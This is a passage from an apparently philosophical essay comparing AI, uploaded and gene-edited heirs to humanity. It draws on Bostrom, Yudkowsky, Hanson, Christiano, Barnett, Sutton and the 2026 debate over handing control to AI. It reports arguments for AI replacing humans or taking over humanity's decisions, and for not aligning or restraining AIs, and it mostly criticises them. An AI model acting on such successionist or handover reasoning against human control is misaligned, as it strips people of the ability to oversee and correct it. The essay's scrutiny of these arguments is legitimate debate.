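People today do many things that bring them no reproductive advantage, which makes these scenarios seem far-fetched, but Bostrom replied that such behaviour may be temporary. A couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes more than a decade to grow up, so for two centuries the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double in days. Average income would then fall towards subsistence, and anyone who spent resources on play would leave fewer copies. Bostrom doubted that play would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, because many such displays exist to attract mates, whom uploads would not need. Uploads could also have an auditor certify their abilities, which would take fewer resources than demonstrating them by writing poems.

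In Bostrom's argument, the risk of losing human values depends on how fast a population can copy itself, not on whether it descends from humans. Uploaded heirs and machine heirs therefore face the same risk. Enhanced heirs are safer as long as they have babies one at a time, though ambitious parents might well edit their children to need less sleep and tolerate more drudgery. Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power, could reliably prevent the loss of human values, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives. A single country that tried this would fall behind its rivals. His candidates for the singleton included a democratic world government and a benevolent superintelligent machine.

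### Why the loss of one value might be enough

Bostrom's uploads start with human values and lose them. An AI might never have them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people judge and revise their morals.)

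He argues that human values have many components, and that a future lacking any one of several of them would be worthless. Evolution put these components into human brains through a long series of accidents, so he sees no reason to expect them in every intelligent mind. On his account, a powerful agent produces only what its goals favour, and once a value is gone, nobody is left who wants to restore it.

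Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all of our values, but without our dislike of repetition, might work out the best possible experience and then replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it really had. A third might make real discoveries with no experience of making them. He has compared leaving out one value to getting one digit of a ten-digit telephone number wrong, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

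Endless repetition would not be pointless by a superintelligence's own standards, however pointless it seems to us. An efficient agent needs to explore only until it has found a good option, and then it does best by repeating it. The human desire for a steady supply of novelty is a separate value that efficiency does not require. Yudkowsky welcomed the idea of a galaxy of strange beings unlike us, with pleasures he could not understand, but he thought it would come about only if somebody who valued it made it happen.

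The essay doesn't discuss enhanced humans, but its argument favours them. A gene-edited child has an altered human brain, which keeps whatever makes people bored, curious or affectionate unless an editor removes it. An AI has to acquire each of these traits in training, and its makers may not know that one is missing. But parents who edited out boredom to produce contented workers would cause the kind of loss that Yudkowsky feared. His examples also involve one mind that remakes the universe to suit itself. A civilisation of many machines with different goals might preserve more, because a value that some of them lacked could survive in others.

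### Descendants who drift

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, thinks this contrast overstates how much our biological descendants will share our values. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he assumed that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even without AI, and they may be more powerful than us while we are still alive. Hanson asked his followers why they feared unaligned AIs so much more than unaligned humans. Most presumed that humans would go on sharing far more of our values, but he thought they could say little about why.

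Suppose, as a made-up example, that each generation of a human lineage keeps 95% of its parents' values and replaces the rest. After *n* generations, 0.95ⁿ of the original values remain, which is about 60% after ten generations and 8% after 50. Suppose also that an AI starts with only 30% of human values and never changes. The human lineage would keep a larger share of the original values than the AI for 23 generations, or about six centuries, and a smaller share after that. If change were fifty times faster, as Hanson expects, the lineage would be down to 8% within a single generation.

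Nobody has measured these rates, and small differences in them greatly change the result. The lineage stays ahead of the AI for 119 generations if each generation keeps 99%, but falls behind at the twelfth if each keeps 90%. The assumption that the AI holds steady is no better supported, since machines that redesign themselves or compete with each other might drift faster than any human family.

The example also assumes that every value is equally easy to lose. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz relates an exchange in which someone called Katja suggests to Hanson that people's instrumental values change a lot while a core, such as wanting to be happy, stays the same. Hanson replies that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us. If Katja is right, there is a limit to how much can be lost. For example, if biology fixes 60% of our values and only the other 40% can change,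 the lineage will always keep at least 60%, however long it lasts. But gene editing can change what biology used to fix, so enhanced heirs can rely on this protection less than ordinary descendants can.

If Yudkowsky is right, the percentage of our values that a successor shares is also a poor measure of its worth. It might share 95% of them but lack an indispensable one, or share far fewer and still have all those that matter.

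The example's most important omission is the reason for the change. Two hundred years ago many people approved of slavery. Their descendants do not, which would count as a loss of values in the example. Most of us think it was an improvement, and one that many people of the time would have accepted if they had heard the arguments and thought them through. If a society instead stopped caring about friendship because people without friends work longer hours, it might lose the same share of its values, but nobody in the earlier society would have endorsed the change on reflection.

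This is a reason not to want a successor's values to stay fixed. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, warns of AIs "locking in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans". It argues that if people hand control to AI, they should choose AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these are far from current practice. An AI that had 30% of our values and never changed would never gain the other 70%, and it would preserve our mistakes. Enhanced descendants are more likely to correct such gaps and mistakes, because each generation grows up arguing with the last and shares most of its standards of argument. But a lineage's values can also change without any reasoning, through fashion, competition and thoughtless editing.

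Hanson goes further and, like Moravec, counts AIs as our descendants because they inherit our culture. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he treats cultural traits such as friendship and law as "genes". He concludes that hostility to AIs is an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours those who favour their descendants.

Even if that is true, it is not a moral reason. Bostrom had already answered the general idea that evolutionary success earns a right to the future. He argued that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but the outcome would still not be good. Hanson's better point is that AIs may inherit a lot from us. The dispute is over whether they would come to care about friendship or only learn to talk about it.

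### Distrust of other humans

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up Hanson's challenge in *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can.) One of them, *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's complaint. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder everyone or seize property, and more likely to have values that lead to a worthless future. Hanson denies both expectations, and if he is right, the extra fear is unjustified.

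One can disagree with Hanson about the facts, but Carlsmith thought an uncomfortable question would remain. Suppose that human values would drift, without any AI, until our descendants were to us like a "paperclip maximiser", the alignment literature's stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Anyone who thinks the prospect of such values justifies fixing the goals of AIs has to say whether it would also justify fixing the goals of our great-grandchildren. For enhanced heirs the question is practical, because their parents could try to fix their goals genetically, and Habermas's objection to programmed children would then apply in full.

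Carlsmith also observed that the theoretical case for fragility is not specific to AI. It rests on the idea that a slightly wrong goal can match the right one in ordinary conditions but lead to very different results when an agent pursues it to an extreme. Someone who loves comfort a little more than adventure makes a good neighbour, but if that person could rearrange a galaxy, an adventurous friend might find the result almost worthless. Without further assumptions about human psychology, the same reasoning applies to any two people.

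Three possibilities could keep distrust from extending to everyone. Perhaps human beings would agree if they reflected for long enough, because their brains are so similar. Perhaps value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks, which would also make a decently trained AI less alarming. Or perhaps the danger comes from letting any one set of values control everything, and the remedy is to divide power. Only the first gives a reason to prefer enhanced heirs to machine heirs, and that reason weakens the more the heirs' brains are edited.

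### Sympathy and trust

Moral concern for AIs can easily turn into a willingness to let them take over. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, separated the two in *When is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018). If an AI can suffer, people ought not to mistreat it, but that does not settle whether it would be good if the AI got what it wants. A being can deserve our sympathy and still be a terrible choice to run the world. Christiano also warned that companies will be able to build AIs that are expert at attracting sympathy, whether or not they deserve it.

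He did not think we should trust AI by default. Optimists compare AIs to the children we raise, but he thought it just as reasonable to compare them to the corporations we create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He called an AI a "good successor" if giving it control is better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction has zero value, such an AI must produce more than 90% of the value that an aligned one would.

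Christiano believed, based on a golden rule argument, that some unaligned AIs would meet this standard. He imagined a civilisation that simulates a planet until intelligent life evolves there, then hands over control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and all of them would avoid the risk of failing at alignment. But selfish civilisations would accept a new world without giving up their own, so the simulators should first test how the simulated people behave and hand over only to those who would do the same in their place. If one civilisation in ten passes, finding a suitable one takes about ten times as much effort. Even a selfish civilisation has a reason to take part, since it cannot rule out that it is inside such a test.

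Christiano admitted that the plan was crazy and impractical, and used it to show that good successors are possible. The simulated people have neither our genes nor our culture. The case for them is that they arose in roughly the way we did and would treat us as we treat them. Enhanced descendants meet the first condition almost automatically, while an AI trained to do profitable work does not. But the second condition could exclude a selfish posthuman caste. Christiano guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms might recover a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment, though he thought further reflection could change that figure to zero or to more than 90%. He still preferred alignment because it leaves people time to decide.

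### Whether AI heirs need be worse

Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about unaligned AIs. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) judges them by total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, regardless of whose it is. AIs with strange goals might still enjoy achieving them. Barnett saw no more intrinsic worth in a man's desire for a luxury watch than in an AI's desire for a paperclip, but satisfying either desire could be good for the one who has it. He also thought AIs were unlikely to have random goals, because developers train them largely on human data. Even an AI that didn't share our preferences would probably have formed its own from human concepts.

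Barnett then argued that a future under human control might produce no more well-being than one under AI control, because few humans are utilitarians. Most people spend their resources on themselves and their families, and many want to preserve wild nature even where another use of the land would support more happiness.

That leaves the wish to preserve the human species for its own sake. Barnett called this view speciesist. He said it could favour, for example, delaying a cure for ageing by a century to make extinction one percentage point less likely, even if billions of people died as a result. He objected to extinction by AI mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time. The machine heirs do nothing wrong by that standard, since they kill nobody.

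Readers of Barnett's essay argued for keeping options open, since an aligned civilisation can still create AI successors later if they turn out to be good ones. Barnett answered that delay is not neutral either. People alive now will be replaced in any case, by the next generation of humans if not by AIs, and he found it arbitrary to give replacement by humans special protection. He is right that waiting has drawbacks, but it is easier to reverse than handing over to AIs. Humans who wait can change their minds, whereas an AI civilisation with no interest in humans would have no reason to bring them back.

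Another reader pointed out that many people think of intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and of joy and curiosity as things humans happen to want. On that view, a very capable AI could lack both. The reader doubted this view, but added that Barnett paid too little attention to what AIs might experience at work, where fear and stress could be useful. Also, an AI that seized power against its makers' wishes would be one whose training had gone wrong, so it might be much less humane than the average AI trained on human writing. This worry applies less to the machine heirs, who take over peacefully.

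### Humanity's potential

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, often describe the worst outcomes as a loss of potential. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers threats to destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to drastically and permanently limit its potential, and does not mention humans. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) refers to humanity's long-term potential, but he did not mean to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. William MacAskill observed in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation could continue after an AI takeover, under the AI's values. On such accounts, machine heirs could fulfil humanity's potential, and enhanced heirs could squander it if they became Bostrom's joyless workers. Barnett pointed out that the usual argument against extinction does not automatically apply to AI, because an asteroid that killed everyone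 might leave the universe empty, whereas an AI that did so would probably leave a civilisation behind.

In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose building humanoid robots to carry on what is best in us if climate change or an incurable virus were about to make extinction unavoidable. They hold that humans collectively have intrinsic value and that our disappearance might be a loss for the whole universe. The robots could learn to imitate particular people, as a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* does in preparing to take the place of a sick girl. A machine-learning system would choose which human traits to pass on, because the world's cultures could hardly agree on a list. Lavazza and Vilaça argue that even robots without consciousness would save part of humanity's value by preserving knowledge and behaving well, and that such robots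 might one day restart biological life.

If value is fragile, letting an algorithm select which human traits to keep is dangerous. A system that filtered out aggression and other faults might also remove something essential that nobody had thought to list, and no humans would be left to notice the loss.

Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), raised different objections. He thought the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction, though he granted that it would be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case. He rejected the idea that a superintelligence that had destroyed humanity might be an acceptable successor, since its makers would have designed it as a tool. He mainly doubted the value of successors without conscious experience. Few people, he argued, would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they wrote a great novel in that time, especially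 if nobody would ever consciously read it. For the same reason, he thought a world of unconscious machines making brilliant discoveries would have little value. He found the case for creating successors much stronger if they were conscious and had our better qualities.

In *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça maintained that such robots would be worth creating, but denied that anyone should hasten human extinction to make room for them. Their proposal is therefore much more modest than Shiller's. They compared AI successors with having no successors at all, on an Earth that can no longer support biological life, and gave no reason to choose machines where enhanced descendants could still survive.

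## From 2015: the call to choose AI as humanity's heir

Lavazza and Vilaça would build successors only as a last resort, but successionists think humanity should welcome AI as its replacement even if humans could survive. Their view became widely known through a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an account in which Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to the digital life of the future, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also described the quarrel in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), took Page to believe that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos.

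Page and Musk's dispute apparently ended their friendship. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had predicted a much worse conflict in *The Artilect War* (2005). He forecast that humanity would divide into Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines, and Terrans, who want to stop them, and that a war between the two would kill billions of people. He also described Cyborgists, who hope to become such machines themselves.

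### The case for an AI heir

Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (teaching machines by trial, error and reward), is probably the most eminent person to welcome AI successors. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable: no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

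Sutton said that power would pass to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans", so his conclusion covers both kinds of successor and gives no reason to prefer AI. The steps in his argument are also less certain than he suggested. No world government exists to forbid human cloning, yet as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human in the three decades since Dolly, although cloning people offers far less profit than AI.

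Alexander doubts that augmented humans could keep up with AI. He observed that people have never merged with their tools, and that implanting swords in people's arms would be a terrible idea even though surgeons could do it. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. If other kinds of thinking follow the same pattern, enhanced heirs could stay in charge only if somebody restrained AI. Anyone who wants them as successors would then have to favour limits on AI for as long as the heirs' civilisation is meant to last.

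Sutton also thinks people should be proud of building AI. He divides the history of the universe into stages, running from dust and stars through planets and life to designed beings. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People design AIs, and those AIs will design others. *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, urged people to embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Gene-edited children would belong to both of the last two stages, because their parents would design some of their genes and copy the rest. It is also doubtful how well engineers understand the AIs they design, and Patel worried about great power passing quickly to "entities we don't fully understand".

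Like Moravec, Sutton compares AIs to children. According to a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". He said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, answered that Page and Sutton wanted to play dice with humanity's future.

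Sutton admitted to Patel that it feels like a choice whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or to be horrified by them. If it is a choice, people who decline to see AIs as their children are not making a mistake. Patel thought kinship would not be enough in any case. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them.

In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat reports that Sutton, at a 2023 conference session, called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones and unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. Enslaving a conscious AI may well be wrong but, as Christiano argued, owing a being decent treatment is no reason to put it in charge. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google added that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is not very reassuring, because humans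 have driven many species to extinction, mostly without meaning to.

Effective accelerationists, members of an online movement to advance technology as fast as possible, argue that thermodynamics favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing and using up energy. They consider intelligent life such an arrangement, and think people should go along with this tendency by building ever larger and smarter civilisations. Alexander quotes a passage from one of the movement's websites that expresses "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

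Dan Faggella, a market researcher who organises symposiums on the subject, is more selective. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. His two main tests are whether it is conscious and whether it can keep developing new powers and experiences of its own.

### Evolution as a guide

Sutton and the effective accelerationists observe that matter has produced life and minds, and infer that people should help to produce whatever comes next. This follows only if it would be good for the process to continue, a premise that Hanson's appeal to natural selection also needs. Sutton spoke of taking "the point of view of the universe", but the universe doesn't have one. The appeal to thermodynamics is also flawed, because thermodynamic laws hold whatever people do, so nobody can choose whether to obey them. Using up energy doesn't make something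 good either, since a forest fire does it very effectively. A commenter on the forum essay *Alignment and succession* advised extreme scepticism towards any mathematics that gives the highest value to a uniform cloud of gas.

Even if our replacement by AI is inevitable, it does not follow that anyone should hurry it along, just as this does not follow from the inevitability of death. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea appeals to people because the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and believing that our replacement would be heroic or at least unavoidable is a relief. That may be so, but a comforting belief can still be true, and successionists have a better argument than inevitability.

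Faggella's tests concern whether a successor would be good, not whether it is next in line. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes Sigal Samuel of Vox, who describes some successionists as going further. They believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, and that it is therefore wrong to hold AIs back or even to align them with human values. This argument also starts from a claim about what is good, but a being morally much better than us would presumably not push us aside against our will.

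Alexander illustrates this with an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are and, like us, have hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. If the aliens want to kill us, Alexander writes, "they're not as superior to us as they think". Like Shiller, he would be much more willing to accept replacement without force.

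He also hoped that AI heirs would be conscious, that they would be distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and that they would care about art, science and philosophy. A machine that wanted only paperclips would study physics to make more of them, but it would have no use for music. Alexander did not expect AIs to meet these conditions by default, and building ones that do would be difficult. Enhanced heirs would meet them at the start, as would uploaded heirs if uploads are conscious. Alexander's conditions therefore make AI a riskier choice of heir without ruling it out.

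### Extensions of us, or replacements

On 5 October 2026, Musk, who had taken humanity's side at his party, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.) *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species.

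Musk does not say in the post what happens to humans after they have served as the bootloader. According to an Axios report that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, Musk has also said that humans will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligence, and has backed technology to amplify the human brain. The comparison to living pets suggests that he may expect humanity to survive but lose its dominant position.

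The day after Musk's post, Torres complained that people who talk of "AI successionism" overlook a disagreement within Silicon Valley. Many people there reject AI successors but want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as they are "extensions of us". Successionists would build AIs from scratch, which would displace us like an invasive species on an island. Torres puts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the first group. Altman has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with a company that offers to preserve his brain for uploading. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres quotes him as saying that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

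Torres expects unmodified humans to die out either way, and so opposes both groups. Posthumans would find us useless and would see better uses for the resources we consume. Some people say they want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side, but Torres thinks this "totally implausible".

This assumes that posthumans would keep others alive only if they were useful. But people generally keep frail grandparents and pandas alive whether or not they are useful. Enhanced people would also have unenhanced relatives, at least for the first few generations, whereas an AI would have none and would care about humans only if its training had led it to. Both kinds of successor might therefore endanger ordinary humans, but AI would be the greater danger. And if the successors are enhanced people, *Homo sapiens* may come to an end without anyone losing anything comparable to what the victims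 of an extermination lose.

### Handing over control

In November 2026, the debate turned to handover, which means giving AI the power to decide humanity's future while humans go on living. Alexander had defended the idea in his essay *Against Against Handover*. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads him as favouring the most complete of several versions, which he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" than direct it himself. An AI that shared our values and understood the world far better than we do would presumably serve those values better than we could, so overruling it would usually make things worse by our own standards.

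Teslo, a scientist and writer, doubted anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent. She also asked what democracy would mean in such a world, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it. These last objections apply even if the AI decides well. Most of us think a woman should choose her own husband, even if her parents might choose a better one.

Axios reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) that many people at the AI company Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, responded the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it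 complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) lists Alexandr Wang of Meta among the other critics. In Axios's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

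In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public. He thinks the real problem is that no AI company has a better plan. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

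Handover differs from succession because humans could live under an AI's rule indefinitely. But it could lead to succession, since an AI with the power to choose humanity's direction might choose one with fewer and fewer humans. In the case of the machine heirs, humans both hand over control and dwindle in number. Teslo's objections concern only the transfer of control, and they would apply equally to rule by a caste of enhanced people.

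### Who would have to agree

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". By that standard, enhancement seems much better than AI succession. A couple who dislike gene editing can have a child without it, and someone who distrusts uploading can stay in their body. But a few companies could build an AI heir, and everyone else would have to accept the result.

But the freedom to refuse enhancement may not last. Suppose 1,000 young people compete for 100 good jobs, and gene editing improves a child's chances. Editing gives a child an advantage if others do not edit and spares the child a disadvantage if they do, so each couple has a reason to edit whatever the others decide. If all of them do it, there are still only 100 jobs, and nobody's chances have improved. Although each couple made its own choice, all of them might have preferred that nobody edit.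 This does not apply to every edit, since resistance to a disease is worth having even if everyone else has it too.

Edited genes also spread to the descendants of people who refused them. Suppose that a tenth of a large population has the same ten edits, on ten different chromosomes and in both copies of each. Nobody makes further edits, the edits do not affect how many children people have, and people choose partners without regard to editing. Each edit then stays at a frequency of 10%. After enough generations of mixing, about 12% of people (0.9²⁰) carry none of the edits. The other 88% carry at least one, although nine people in ten originally refused. A single edit does not make anyone posthuman, and the refusers' descendants chose their own partners.

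Even under such pressure, people who refuse enhancement keep some control over their own lives. The Amish do without many technologies their neighbours consider indispensable. A government could also protect people who refuse enhancement, or ban edits that only help one child to beat another. People who refuse an AI heir have no comparable way to live without it once it is in charge.

Future generations consent to neither kind of succession, but no child consents to unedited genes either, so lack of consent can't be what makes editing wrong. The two kinds of succession still differ in how much freedom they leave to later generations. Edited people could reverse many of the edits in their own children if they kept good records, while people born under an AI's rule could reverse nothing important unless the AI let them.

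In the case of the machine heirs, people decide for themselves to have few children or none, which is as voluntary as enhancement. Humanity would not die out if even a small group went on having large families. But people may never have agreed to let AIs run civilisation. If they had agreed after long debate, and had a way to change their minds, the objection from consent would be much weaker. A bare majority would hardly be enough, though, for a decision this large and this hard to undo. Sutton pointed out that most of humanity has no influence over who controls nuclear weapons either, but few people regard that as a model to follow.

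Most Americans would probably refuse this call at present. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. In the survey, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. In a poll described in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI included replacement and extinction.

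Some of the pollsters are not neutral. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and ITIF, a technology policy think tank, accused Blue Rose in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) of testing a baseless claim about job losses in an earlier survey. But a university-led survey, reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, also found that Americans prefer humans to make consequential decisions. Younger people may be more willing to let AI make them. The Heartland Institute (2025) and Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, and 41% supported giving advanced AI the authority to control most public policy decisions.

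These figures all concern AI, so they cannot show that people would prefer enhanced humans as successors. Older polling suggests little enthusiasm for those either. In 2018, the Pew Research Center found that 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 19% thought it appropriate to do so to make the baby more intelligent. Pew did not ask people to choose humanity's successor, and many respondents would presumably have said they did not want one.
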